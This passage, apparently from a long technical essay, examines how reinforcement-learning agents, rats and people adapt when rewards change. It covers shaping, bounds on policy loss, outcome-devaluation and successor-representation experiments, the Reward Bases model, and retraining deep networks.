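While x is below 5, the value stays at 4.5 and the best turn is right. Above 5, the value rises by 0.9 for each unit of x and the best turn is left. Raising x from 4.99 to 5.01 changes the value only from 4.5 to 4.509, but it switches the best action at S. In general, Ng and Russell's inequalities divide the space of rewards into regions with flat borders. Inside a region, the same policy stays optimal and values change linearly. Crossing a border changes the best action in at least one state, but the optimal value does not jump.

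The size of a reward change therefore doesn't determine whether a new policy is needed. If x falls from 10 to 6, the old policy is still optimal and the successor table still gives the right values. If x falls from 5.01 to 4.99, the old policy is no longer optimal, though keeping it lowers the return by only 0.009.

The maximum also means that stored optimal values do not average correctly. The optimal values of S for x = 2 and x = 10 are 4.5 and 9, which average 6.75, but the optimal value for x = 6, halfway between, is 5.4. Any error makes the average too high, because the two values allow a different best turn for each reward, while the agent has to make one choice for the average reward. *Reward Bases* handles a new mixture of food and water with a weighted sum of value functions, which is therefore exact only when all the value functions belong to the same policy.

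The three-state problem needs only three linear functions: one for turning left, one for turning right and taking exit a, and one for turning right and taking exit b. An agent that stored all three could respond correctly to any change in the exit rewards by choosing the route whose function gives the largest value. The grid may have as many as 4¹⁰⁰ functions, so an agent can store only a small selection.

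### Changes that leave the best policy alone

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every policy's value by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The numbers in a stored Q are then wrong, but a greedy agent still picks the right actions. A Boltzmann policy with β = 0.2, however, turns left in the three-state problem 71 per cent of the time, and should turn left 86 per cent of the time if all rewards double. A designer has to double β to get the new policy from the old.

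Potential-based shaping is a less obvious case. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999, and Skalse and colleagues restate and extend their result. The designer picks any function Φ (the potential) that gives a number to each state and 0 to states where the episode has ended, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a run of n steps, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

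The sum telescopes because the γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and later terms cancel in the same way. The term γⁿΦ(sₙ) is 0 if the episode has ended, and otherwise shrinks towards 0 as n grows. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent's actions cannot change its starting state. Every action value at a state s therefore falls by Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. For example, if Φ is 10 at L and 0 elsewhere, turning left gives a reward of 9 immediately and the exit at L gives 0, so turning left is still worth 9.

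Designers use shaping to add intermediate rewards that guide a learner toward a distant one. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that a learner given shaping rewards based on a potential Φ makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial Q-values include Φ. When such shaping is added to the reward, subtracting Φ(s) from every entry for state s makes a stored Q-table correct again, with no new experience.

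A shaping change can still lead an agent that keeps learning to make a mistake it would have avoided had it stopped learning. Suppose the reward for both turns at S drops by 7, which is shaping with a potential of 7 at S. The true values fall to 2 for left and −2.5 for right, so left is still best. But the greedy Q-learner from the three-state problem, with a learning rate of 0.5, updates only the entry for the turn it takes. Its entry for left falls from 9 to 5.5 and then to 3.75, while its entry for right stays at 4.5. In the third episode it therefore turns right, which lowers that entry to 1, and then it goes back to turning left.

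Adding the same constant c to every reward does not change which policies are optimal if episodes never end, because it adds c/(1 − γ) to every value. Skalse and colleagues point out that this is shaping with an equal potential in every state. The optimal policies also stay the same in the three-state problem, where every episode lasts exactly two actions. They can change when the agent can influence how long an episode lasts.

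Suppose S also has an exit that gives a reward of 8. Turning left is worth 9, so the agent should turn left instead of taking the exit. If we subtract 2 from every reward, the exit gives 6 and turning left is worth −2 + 0.9 × 8 = 5.2, so the agent should leave at once. Adding a constant has the opposite effect. In a maze where reaching the goal gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode, adding 1 to every reward makes an endless walk worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Stepping onto the goal is worth only 6, so the agent should avoid it.

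### How much an outdated policy can lose

When the old policy is no longer optimal, we can still limit the damage if the rewards changed only a little. Suppose that no reward changed by more than ε. Then the value of any one policy changes by at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ). Let "old" be the policy that was optimal before the change and "new" the one that is optimal after it. Three comparisons give the bound:

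1. The new policy is worth at most ε/(1 − γ) more under the new reward than it was under the old reward.
2. Under the old reward, the new policy was worth no more than the old policy.
3. The old policy is worth at most ε/(1 − γ) less under the new reward than it was under the old reward.

Adding these up, an agent that keeps the old policy loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

The loss sometimes reaches the limit. For example, a machine has two buttons that each give a reward of 5, and an agent always presses the left one. If the left button's reward falls to 4 and the right one's rises to 6, the agent gets 2 less on every press than it would from the right button. With γ = 0.9, the total discounted loss is 20, which equals the limit of 2 × 1/(1 − 0.9).

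The loss is usually much smaller than the bound. Lowering the exit at L from 10 to 2 gives ε = 8 and a bound of 160, but the actual loss is 4.5 − 1.8 = 2.7. For tasks that never end, we can tighten the bound by replacing 2ε with the difference between the largest and smallest changes in reward, counting decreases as negative. For example, if every reward rises by 3, the tighter bound is 0.

For rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can have a value above 1/(1 − γ), so the bound is a fraction 2ε of that maximum. If the reward changes by 0.05, the loss is at most a tenth of the maximum. When ε is 0.5 or more, the bound is at least as large as the maximum and excludes no possible loss. Moving a goal with a reward of 1 from one place to another gives ε = 1, so the guarantee is useful only for small corrections to a reward.

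Barreto and colleagues prove a bound of the same form, but their ε measures errors in stored action values. If those values are within ε of a policy's true values, an agent that acts greedily on them does at most 2ε/(1 − γ) worse than that policy. An error of ε in the reward can cause an error of up to ε/(1 − γ) in the values, so using the size of a reward change as ε in their bound would understate the possible loss.

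### Agents that can reach many goals

A policy that takes a goal as input may have to preserve much more than one trained for a single reward. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, argue that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment's transitions, even if its designers trained it without one. Their method derives this model from the agent's policy and its goals. They describe this as the missing third inference alongside planning, which derives a policy from a transition model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning, which derives a goal from a policy and a transition model.

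The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and acts deterministically. Each goal is either a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible, where δ is its failure rate.

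The proof works by offering the agent pairs of goals. To find the probability P that action a in state s leads to s′, imagine asking it to return to s and take a again and again, n times in all. The agent may aim either for at most r arrivals at s′ or for more than r. If r is small, "more than r" is the easier goal, and if r is large, "at most r" is easier. A competent agent therefore switches from one to the other when r is near the typical number of arrivals, and its actions reveal which goal it is pursuing. If it switches at around 15 arrivals out of 50, P must be about 0.3. Richens and colleagues show that the error in this estimate is at most

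√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and an optimal agent, the bound on the error is 0.1 when n is 51 and 0.05 when n is 201. A failure rate of one half raises the first figure only to 0.14. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. When P is 0.01 and n is 51, the error can be 0.02, twice the probability, so the agent need not have learned that the event can happen.

A further test of the method used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

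The result does not carry over to an agent trained for one reward, because the method queries the agent about many goals and such an agent has no input for them. No cleverer method could recover the transition probabilities from its policy either, because a single deterministic policy for the grid holds 200 bits, far too few to determine 40,000 arbitrary probabilities with any accuracy. In the three-state problem, "turn left" would be optimal whether turning right led to R or straight to an exit that gives no reward. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that handles only immediate goals, however well, need not have learned anything about the transition probabilities.

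The theorem also does not guarantee that a many-goal agent will follow a change of reward. Richens and colleagues prove only that the policy encodes the model, and leave open whether the agent uses it to plan. If the new reward amounts to one of the goals that the agent accepts, its designer can ask for that goal. For any other reward, someone would have to extract the transition model and plan with it outside the agent. The extracted model would be suitable for that because it predicts next states, unlike the value-equivalent models that some planning agents learn, which need only predict rewards and values correctly.

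Richens and colleagues list the assumption of full observation as a limitation of their proof. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that see only part of their environment.

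## Reward changes tested on rats and people

Psychologists infer a rat's action values by changing what a reward is worth and watching what the animal does next, because they can't read the values directly as they could from a Q-table. If the rat keeps working for a reward it no longer wants, its behaviour probably comes from a value or a policy stored during training.

### Outcome devaluation

The standard test, called outcome devaluation, has three stages. A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then removes the lever and makes the food unattractive, for example by making the rat ill after it eats. Finally, the experimenter returns the lever, but pressing it no longer produces food. If it did, the rat could learn from eating the food that pressing was no longer worthwhile, and the test would measure new learning.

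In 1981, Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever in this way and also gave them a second food that they did not have to work for. The rats earned sugar pellets by pressing, and Adams and Dickinson then paired these pellets with injections of lithium chloride, which causes illness. After several pairings, these rats ate fewer pellets than rats that had fallen ill at other times. They also pressed less when they were returned to the lever, which no longer delivered pellets.

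A Q-learner in the rats' position would have pressed as much as before, like the agent in the three-state problem that visits L repeatedly but never travels there from S. A rat can stop at once if it remembers that pressing produces pellets and checks what pellets are now worth to it.

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports that numerous studies have produced habits in healthy rats simply by overtraining them, which means continuing the rewarded practice long after the rats have learned the task. An overtrained rat keeps pressing for food that it has come to dislike.

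In an influential 2005 explanation, Daw, Niv and Dayan suggested that the brain estimates values both by planning and by looking up stored values, and relies on whichever estimate is less uncertain. Early in training, planning gives the less uncertain estimate because it can combine a few observed transitions straight away, while reward information reaches stored values only one step at a time. After long practice the stored values are accurate, but planning still takes effort and can go wrong at each predicted step. The brain therefore comes to rely on the stored values, which do not follow a later change in the food's value.

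Both an outdated Q-table and a policy that links the sight of the lever directly to pressing would produce continued pressing, so the behavior doesn't show what the rat has stored. Psychologists usually define a habit as a direct link between a stimulus and a response, which is closer to a policy.

Even a rat that is sensitive to devaluation may have to learn from experience how a change in its needs affects the value of a food. Rats that learn to press a lever for an unfamiliar food while full don't press more when they are later hungry, unless they have eaten that food while hungry. A rat can know what the lever produces and still not press more, because the value it remembers for the food is out of date.

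### The search for habits in people

Psychologists have had much more trouble producing the effect of overtraining in people. De Wit and colleagues report five failed attempts to induce habits experimentally. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, used the other standard test, in which the reward keeps its value but responding now prevents its delivery. A person acting from habit should keep responding. This test did not detect habits after long training either.

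Some apparent habits may also come from weak devaluation. If a participant still wants the outcome a little, it makes sense to keep working for it. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue that experimenters can then mistake goal-directed actions for habits. A convincing test has to check that the participant no longer wants the outcome when making the choice.

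Given these failures, the evidence that practice causes a shift from planned to stored values comes mainly from work with animals. The failures don't rule out habits in people, because a few laboratory sessions are short compared with years of driving the same route, and participants who know they are in an experiment may deliberate more than usual.

### A cue for very salty water

A bodily need can change the reward function while the food stays the same, as a rat's need for salt does. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* describes recordings from dopamine neurons, midbrain cells involved in learning about reward. When rats with normal sodium levels tasted a salty solution, they licked less and the activity of these neurons fell below its usual level. After the rats had lost sodium, they licked vigorously and the neurons responded more strongly than they had to sugar.

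In those recordings the rats were tasting the salt. In 2013, Robinson and Berridge tested whether a cue for salt also changes value before the rat has tasted salt in its new state. Millidge and colleagues use this experiment as a central test of their model.

The rats learned about two metal levers. One slid briefly into the cage before a sugar solution went directly into the rat's mouth, and the other before a solution as salty as the Dead Sea. The levers were only signals, so pressing or avoiding them had no effect on what followed. The rats approached the sugar lever and learned to keep away from the salt lever, which had only ever predicted a disgusting taste.

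Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with a hormone and a diuretic, which together created a severe need for salt. When the rats first encountered the salt lever in this state, they jumped on it and gnawed it. The solution had always tasted unpleasant to them, so they had never experienced the lever together with a pleasant taste. Neural activity also rose in brain regions involved in motivation, including the nucleus accumbens and the orbitofrontal cortex.

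The bodily state was also new to the rats. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* points out that laboratory animals almost never experience sodium deficiency, because their food contains plenty of salt. The rats could not have learned earlier that salt is good when the body needs it.

An ordinary value learner would have avoided the lever. Suppose the salt solution is worth −10 to a rat with normal sodium and +10 to a rat that needs salt. If we ignore discounting, the lever's stored value is −10 at the end of training. The injection does not change this value, so the learner stays away at the next encounter. If the solution then arrives and tastes good, a learning rate of 0.5 raises the stored value to 0, and a second taste raises it to 5. The learner would not approach until the third encounter, but the rats approached at the first.

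The experiment does not show how the rats did this. A planner could predict salt from the lever and score the salt by current need. An agent with a successor representation could change its reward for salt and recompute the lever's value. Millidge and colleagues argue that both methods require more computation than the task needs, and point out that fruit flies, which have no cortex, also adjust their behaviour to hunger and thirst.

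The experiment also measured approach to a signal, which is simpler than choosing an action. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* reports that rats also work less for salt when their sodium is balanced and more when it is depleted. Lever pressing for food, as described above, does not always follow hunger so directly. An immediate change in a cue's attraction therefore does not guarantee that every learned action will change with it.

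### One value function for each kind of reward

In the Reward Bases model, the agent stores a separate value function for each basic kind of reward. The total reward at a state x is a weighted sum:

r(x) = Σᵢ mᵢ rᵢ(x)

Here rᵢ(x) is the amount of reward of kind i, such as food or water, and mᵢ is how much the animal currently wants it. After moving from x to x′, the agent computes a separate prediction error for each kind and corrects the corresponding value function:

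δᵢ = rᵢ(x) + γVᵢ(x′) − Vᵢ(x)

Vᵢ(x) ← Vᵢ(x) + α δᵢ

This is ordinary temporal-difference learning, repeated for each kind of reward. The current weights enter again only when the agent needs an overall value:

V(x) = Σᵢ mᵢ Vᵢ(x)

Suppose the salt lever's V for salt is 1, meaning that it predicts one unit of salt. With normal sodium levels the weight might be −10, giving the lever a value of −10. After the injection, the weight and the lever's value both become +10, while the stored prediction of one unit of salt remains correct.

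Millidge and colleagues suggest that the weight could be proportional to the body's ideal level of a substance minus its present level. The weight for salt is then negative when the body has too much and positive when it has too little. The body could compute this difference the first time it runs short of salt, so the rat would not need to have been short of salt before.

Their simulation of the experiment has two cues, one for sugar and one for salt, and reproduces the immediate reversal. They assume that the rat has a built-in value function for salt, whose weight turns positive after the injection. They also scale the simulated values to match the recorded amount of approach. The simulation shows that these assumptions are enough to produce the reversal, but gives little independent evidence that the rat's brain works this way.

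In a second example, the agent wanders at random for 1,000 steps over a 6 × 6 grid containing three objects of different kinds. Each object has its own reward function, which gives 5 at that object's square and −0.1 everywhere else. With all three weights set to 1, the sum of the stored value functions equals the value function that an ordinary learner learns from the total reward. If the weights change to 1, 0.5 and 0, the agent multiplies each stored value function by its new weight and adds the results, without taking any more steps on the grid. It stores 3 × 36 = 108 numbers, while a successor table for the same grid has 36 × 36 = 1,296.

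A separate simulation tested whether this helps the agent reach its goal. Only one of the three objects was valuable at a time, and the valuable object changed after a set number of episodes. The ordinary learner had to relearn its values after each switch. The Reward Bases and successor agents also needed some retraining, but both recovered much faster, at about the same speed.

Animals don't seem to learn about every kind of reward equally well at all times. Fish that first met a stimulus while hungry later chose it over an equally palatable alternative more often than fish that first met it while full. To account for such results, Millidge and colleagues multiply each prediction error by the current weight. In their derivation the weight enters the update twice:

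Vᵢ(x) ← Vᵢ(x) + α mᵢ² δᵢ

This version learns fastest when the need is greatest. It learns nothing when the weight is 0, so a rat that was indifferent to salt during training would have nothing useful stored when it later ran short of salt. Because the weight is squared, a strong dislike also speeds up learning, so a rat that finds salt disgusting would still learn how much salt each lever predicts, as the model requires.

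### Whether the weighted sum gives the best behaviour

As explained earlier, a weighted sum of value functions is exact only if they share one policy. Millidge and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write that their method allows "instant generalisation of the optimal value function" to any weighted mixture of the stored rewards. In the grid example the shared policy is a random walk, so the sum measures how well a random walk would do under the new weights.

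In a hypothetical example, a rat at a junction can go left to a dish with 6 units of food and 6 units of water, or right to a chamber with two doors. One door leads to 10 units of food and the other to 10 units of water, and the rat can open only one. If the rat learned its values while choosing doors at random, the chamber has a stored value of 5 for food and 5 for water. If it instead learned the food values while always seeking food and the water values while always seeking water, the chamber has a stored value of 10 for each. These values ignore discounting.

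| Current need | Left | Right, values learned under random choices | Right, values learned under separate policies | Right, true best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food only | 6 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Food and water equally | 12 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

With values from random choices, the hungry rat turns left and gets 6 units of food instead of the 10 on the right. With values from separate policies, it chooses correctly when it needs only food. But when it needs both food and water, it adds up 10 units of food and 10 units of water that it can't collect together, so it turns right and gets 10 units in total instead of 12.

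Acting greedily on the values of an old policy is called a policy improvement step. The resulting policy is at least as good as the old one under the new reward. In the example, a hungry rat that chose every turn and door at random would average 5.5, and the greedy choice raises this to 6. Reaching 10 requires learning the values of the improved policy and then improving it again. The Reward Bases model can take the first step without further experience, but later steps require more learning or a model of the environment.

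This may partly explain why the simulated agents needed retraining after each change of object. Millidge and colleagues attribute this need to inaccurate values learned from limited experience, which is also plausible. The salt experiment could not reveal the problem because the solution arrived whatever the rat did, so the rat's policy had no effect on how much salt the lever predicted.

### Evidence from dopamine neurons

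Dopamine neurons tend to fire more when an outcome is better than predicted and less when it is worse. In the standard theory, they all carry the same prediction error, the δ of temporal-difference learning. If the brain keeps separate value functions for food and drink, it needs separate errors to train them, so some dopamine neurons should respond more to errors in predicting food and others more to errors in predicting drink.

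To look for such neurons, Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings by Lak and colleagues from 19 dopamine neurons in one monkey. Each time, the monkey saw one of five pictures, each predicting a particular amount of juice or banana, and received the reward 1.5 seconds later. Its earlier choices between pictures had shown how much it valued each reward. It liked the largest amount of juice and the largest amount of banana best, so under the standard theory the pictures predicting them should both have produced a strong response in the same neurons.

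The responses to the two pictures were almost uncorrelated across neurons. One neuron responded strongly to the amount of juice but fired below its usual rate when the monkey saw the picture for the larger amount of banana. In 7 of the 19 neurons, the effect of value on firing depended significantly on the type of reward. Chance would produce about one such neuron at the threshold used, and none of 1,000 random shuffles of the data produced as many as 7.

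All 19 neurons also responded to overall value to some degree, so the recordings don't fit a brain with a separate set of neurons for each kind of reward. Most neurons seemed to carry different mixtures of the food and drink errors. Millidge and colleagues simulated a network with such mixtures and random connections from dopamine neurons back to the cells that store values, and it still learned the correct values for each kind of reward.

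The paper calls this test preliminary, and data from one monkey are weak evidence for a general claim. The recordings also support only half of the model. They suggest that the brain computes separate errors, but they can't show that the brain weights the stored values by current need, because the monkey's needs did not change.

A study in rats comes closer to testing that. The rats pressed one lever for food and another for sugar solution, and the experimenters let them fill up on one of these before a session. On the first trial afterwards, the rats released less dopamine when the lever for the unwanted reward appeared than when the other lever did. They had not yet received the unwanted reward from that lever since filling up on it, so an ordinary value learner would have had no new outcome to learn from. The Reward Bases model reproduces the difference, though Millidge and colleagues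 fitted its weights to the recorded responses. A planner that scored each predicted reward by current need could also produce it.

### Hunger as part of the state

A simpler explanation is that hunger is just another input. A network that receives both its location and its level of hunger can learn to go to food when hungry and elsewhere when full. The reward function does not have to change after training, because the reward for eating already depends on hunger, which is part of the state.

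Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, develop this idea in detail. Homeostasis is the regulation of quantities such as temperature and blood sugar around an ideal level. They define a drive D that grows with the distance between the body's present state and its ideal state. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

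r = D(before) − D(after)

In one simple case, the drive is the square of the shortage or excess. If an animal is 4 units short of salt, eating one unit reduces the drive from 16 to 9, for a reward of 7. At 1 unit short, the same amount of salt gives a reward of 1. At the ideal level, it creates an excess and gives a reward of −1, so the same salt can give a positive or negative reward depending on how much the animal already has.

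Keramati and Gutkin prove that maximising these rewards is equivalent to keeping the body close to its ideal state, provided the animal discounts the future. We can see why with the cancellation used earlier for potential-based shaping. If Dₜ is the drive at time t, the discounted rewards add up to

Σₜ γᵗ (Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Dₜ₊₁

The animal cannot change its starting drive D₀, so it maximizes reward by minimizing the discounted sum of later drives. With γ = 1, the later drives cancel over any finite stretch of time except for the final one, so a dangerous detour would be as good as a safe route that ended in the same bodily state.

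The agent learns over combinations of external states, such as places, and internal states, such as blood sugar. This accounts well for hunger and thirst, which an animal experiences many times. It also allows for learned anticipation. Rats that repeatedly received alcohol after a particular signal showed smaller and smaller drops in body temperature over eight days. On the ninth day they got the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. In the model, the animal learns to warm itself at the signal because this keeps its temperature closer to the ideal.

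The salt experiment is hard to explain with any learner that treats need as an input. Every time the rats encountered the salt lever in training, their sodium level was normal and the salt was unpleasant. A table with separate entries for each bodily state would have had no data to update its entries for severe salt need. A network would produce an output for the new input, but nothing in its training would ensure that the output was to approach the lever. Millidge and colleagues add that such a learner needs more data, since it has to learn the effect of every level of need from experience.

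Their reply is convincing against a learner that begins with no knowledge of how needs affect rewards, but weaker against a network whose structure already encodes that knowledge. A network that multiplies a predicted amount of salt by the body's shortage of salt can respond correctly to a shortage larger than any it was trained on. But this network is a version of the Reward Bases model. Both can respond correctly because of the multiplication, which in an animal probably evolved.

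### Changes of reward and changes of route in people

Outcome devaluation can distinguish a planner from a learner with stored action values, but not from an agent with a successor representation, because the planner and that agent both adjust when the value of a familiar outcome changes. The three changes in the three-state problem do distinguish them. Momennejad and colleagues tested similar changes on people in 2017, and Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues later adapted one of those tasks in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026).

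In Momennejad and colleagues' first experiment, 58 participants watched sequences of three pictures that led to different rewards, and said which starting picture they preferred. They then saw only the later parts of the sequences. In some games the final rewards had swapped places, and in others the middle pictures led to different final pictures. When participants rated the starting pictures again, their preferences changed more after the rewards had changed than after the transitions had. A planner that had learned both changes would have adjusted equally to each, while a learner with stored values would have adjusted to neither.

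A rival explanation is that people might plan in both cases but learn about new transitions more slowly than about new rewards. Suppose each observation shifts the prediction one fifth of the way from the old destination to the new one. After three observations, the old destination still has a weight of 0.8³, or about 0.51, so a planner would keep its old choice. If it learned about rewards faster, it would already have adjusted to a change of reward.

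A second experiment addressed this with a game where participants moved through the rooms of a castle. It added a policy revaluation like Change 2 in the three-state problem, placing a large new reward in a room that participants previously had little reason to visit. They had to learn about a new reward but no new transitions, so slow learning about transitions should not have mattered. A successor table for their old policy should still have failed.

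After exclusions, 88 participants remained. Their odds of correctly changing their first choice were about 2.2 times as high after an ordinary reward revaluation as after a change of transitions, and 1.9 times as high as after a policy revaluation. The policy and transition conditions did not differ significantly. This pattern was expected from a successor representation and was evidence against the explanation based on unequal learning rates.

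People still did better than a successor table alone would allow. Compared with a control condition in which the best route stayed the same, the odds of switching were about 10 times as high after a change of transitions and 12 times as high after a policy revaluation. Momennejad and colleagues therefore proposed that people use a successor table but correct some of its errors, either by planning or by replaying memories.

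Musial and colleagues tested the idea on 520 participants with a larger task. Participants searched a virtual apartment for cash or a virtual bar for drinks. Each environment had ten rooms and four routes from the entrance. In the learning phase, participants made 24 trips, and the first four took them along each route once. They then made nine trips that started partway through the environment, during which they encountered the change. Finally, they chose a route from the entrance five times without seeing the results.

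The table gives predictions for four kinds of change. "Old policy" and "random policy" describe how the agent behaved while learning its successor table. The last two columns show the odds of switching routes relative to the odds of switching by mistake in a control condition.

| Change | Stored values | Table for old policy | Table for random policy | Planner | Odds ratio, 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment | Odds ratio, all 520 |
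|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small reward becomes large | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | 1,548 | 408 |
| Large reward in an empty room on a familiar route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | 927 | 391 |
| Large reward in a room off the familiar routes | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | 994 | about 321 |
| Rooms lead to different next rooms | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | 1.3 | 16 |

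Odds ratios exaggerate differences in success rates when one of the rates is close to 0. For example, an increase from 1 switch in 1,000 trials to 500 in 1,000 gives an odds ratio of 999. Even so, the last row differs greatly from the others. The low-risk drinkers in the apartment adapted to all three changes of reward, but after a change of transitions they switched no more often than in the control condition.

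The participants' success with the new reward off the familiar routes contradicts the 2017 finding. It rules out an ordinary successor table as the main explanation and makes a planner that learns transitions slowly plausible again. Musial and colleagues found that such a planner reproduces the overall pattern, but they favour a successor table learned under a random policy, perhaps during the four initial trips that covered every route. That table would include visits to the rooms that participants later avoided.

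This explanation did modestly better in Musial and colleagues' statistical comparison. They combined each candidate with some use of stored values and scored the combinations on a measure that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. Across all participants, a random-policy table reduced to a few important rooms averaged 125.8 and the planner averaged 130.9, with standard errors of about 2.3. They had not specified the random-policy models before collecting the data, and they acknowledge that the results do not exclude the planner.

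Response times are harder to interpret. Participants took an average of 552 milliseconds to respond after a change of transitions and about 600 to 615 after the changes of reward. Musial and colleagues consider this evidence against planning, which should take time in every condition. They suggest that people chose faster after a change of transitions because their reward estimates were unchanged and one route still looked clearly better. But a planner that had barely updated its transition estimates would also rate one route clearly higher. In Momennejad and colleagues' first experiment, responses were instead slower after a change of transitions, which they took as a possible sign of extra planning.

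Musial and colleagues also found that participants adapted less well to changes of reward in the bar than in the apartment, whether or not they were high-risk drinkers. Participants had learned the original routes equally well in both places, and in the best-fitting model the difference came from greater use of stored values in the bar. The researchers had expected high-risk drinkers to depend more on successor representations, particularly in the bar, but found no such difference between the groups. How well people adapt to a new reward may therefore depend partly on where they make the choice.

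More practice with the changed rooms could show which of the two remaining explanations is right. With the learning rate used above, the weight of an old destination falls from 0.51 after three observations to about 0.11 after ten, so a slow-learning planner should eventually choose the new route. A person relying on a successor table should keep choosing the old route, however often they revisit the later rooms, until they start a trip from the entrance.

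## Retraining a deep network for a new reward

The Q-learner in the three-state problem had only five numbers to correct after a change of reward, and correcting one did not change the other four. A deep network can have millions of weights, and each weight affects the output for many states, so a correction for one state also changes the outputs for others. This speeds up learning when the states need similar corrections, but makes the other outputs worse when they don't. Anyone retraining such a network for a new reward has to decide how much of its earlier training to keep.

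### Four ways to retrain

The designer can start again by giving the network random weights, deleting the old experience and repeating the training process with the new reward. This is always possible, and nothing left over from the old reward can interfere. It may take as much time and computation as the first training run did.

Fine-tuning continues from the old weights, so it needs less training than starting from scratch. The agent starts by acting with its old policy, receives the new reward and updates its weights as before. The network's inputs and outputs have to suit the new task, but the designer doesn't need a formula for the new reward, because the agent can discover the reward by acting.

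Many agents also keep a replay buffer, which records the state, action, reward and next state for each past step. The designer can recompute each reward in the buffer with the new reward function, then train either the old network or a fresh one on the result.

Finally, the designer can keep the lower layers and replace the output layer. The lower layers turn raw input, such as the pixels of a game screen, into features, and the output layer turns the features into action values or probabilities. A new output layer needs much less training than a whole network, but it can only use what the old features preserve. A network trained to collect coins may have discarded the colour of the walls. If the new reward depends on that colour, the lower layers need retraining too.

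### Recomputing the rewards of old experience

When the reward changes, the recorded next states remain correct. Suppose an agent in the three-state problem has stored every transition at least once, and the reward for exit b then rises from 0 to 20. The designer changes the reward in the record of exit b to match. With a learning rate of 0.5, training on that record raises the entry for exit b from 0 to 10, and training on the record of the right turn then raises the entry for turning right from 4.5 to 6.75. A second pass raises the two entries to 15 and about 10.1. Turning left is still worth 9, so the agent now turns right, although it has taken no new steps.

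Relabelling stored experience for a new reward requires the new reward function and a buffer that records everything the function depends on. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) states the first condition for agents that take a goal as input. The goal does not affect the transitions, so a designer can relabel a run towards one goal as a run towards another if the reward function for the second goal is available. For example, if an agent sets out for the door but ends up at the window, the designer can relabel the run as a successful attempt to reach the window.

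Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, prepare for the change by storing the parts of the reward separately. Their robots receive a base reward for the task and an auxiliary reward for moving smoothly or saving effort, which combine as

r = (1 − w) · r_base + w · r_aux

If a step has a base reward of 1 and an auxiliary reward of −0.4, raising w from 0 to 0.5 changes its total from 1 to 0.3. The program calculates this total each time it draws the step from the buffer, so the stored rewards never go out of date.

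Without such a correction, old records pull the values back towards the old reward, as replayed memories did in the three-state problem. If only one record in a hundred of the exit at L dates from after its fall from 10 to 2, a network trained on the buffer will learn the average, 9.92. (Agents that train inside a learned world model can have the same trouble.)

The old data must also cover the behaviour that the new reward favours. An agent that has only turned left has no record of exit b to correct. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) points out that reusing a pretrained policy and reusing its data are different tests, and that exploration methods may rank differently on the two. It took an algorithm that learns from fixed datasets and trained it on buffers collected by several exploration methods. Only the buffer from the paper's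 own method, ROVER, led to success on the hardest goal in an environment with many rooms. The paper attributes the difference to how the data were distributed, because the algorithm favours transitions that the data support well. By the same reasoning, an excellent policy for the old reward can leave poor data for a new one, because it keeps visiting the same few states.

Old data also come from an old policy. Q-learning can use them because its update uses the estimated value of the best next action, regardless of which policy collected the data. Ordinary policy-gradient methods need data from a policy close to the current one. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of old data on OpenAI Five, a system that plays the team video game Dota 2. They trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient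 method that limits how far each update can move the policy. In early training, learning slowed significantly when the data came from about eight network versions earlier, a gap of only a few minutes. Using each sample two or three times could halve the speed of learning. A designer using PPO therefore gains little from correcting the rewards in months of old games.

### Why a confident policy is slow to change

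Most policy networks that choose among separate actions output a number for each action, called a logit, and convert the logits θ into probabilities with the softmax function:

π(a) = exp(θₐ) / Σ_b exp(θ_b)

For a single state, the policy gradient with respect to one logit is

∂J/∂θₐ = π(a) [ Q(a) − V ]

where J is the expected return. *Beyond Stationarity* (2023) uses this form in its convergence proofs. The difference in brackets is the action's advantage, the amount by which it beats the policy's average. The probability multiplies the advantage, which is why the policy that turned left 99 per cent of the time in the three-state problem changed so slowly.

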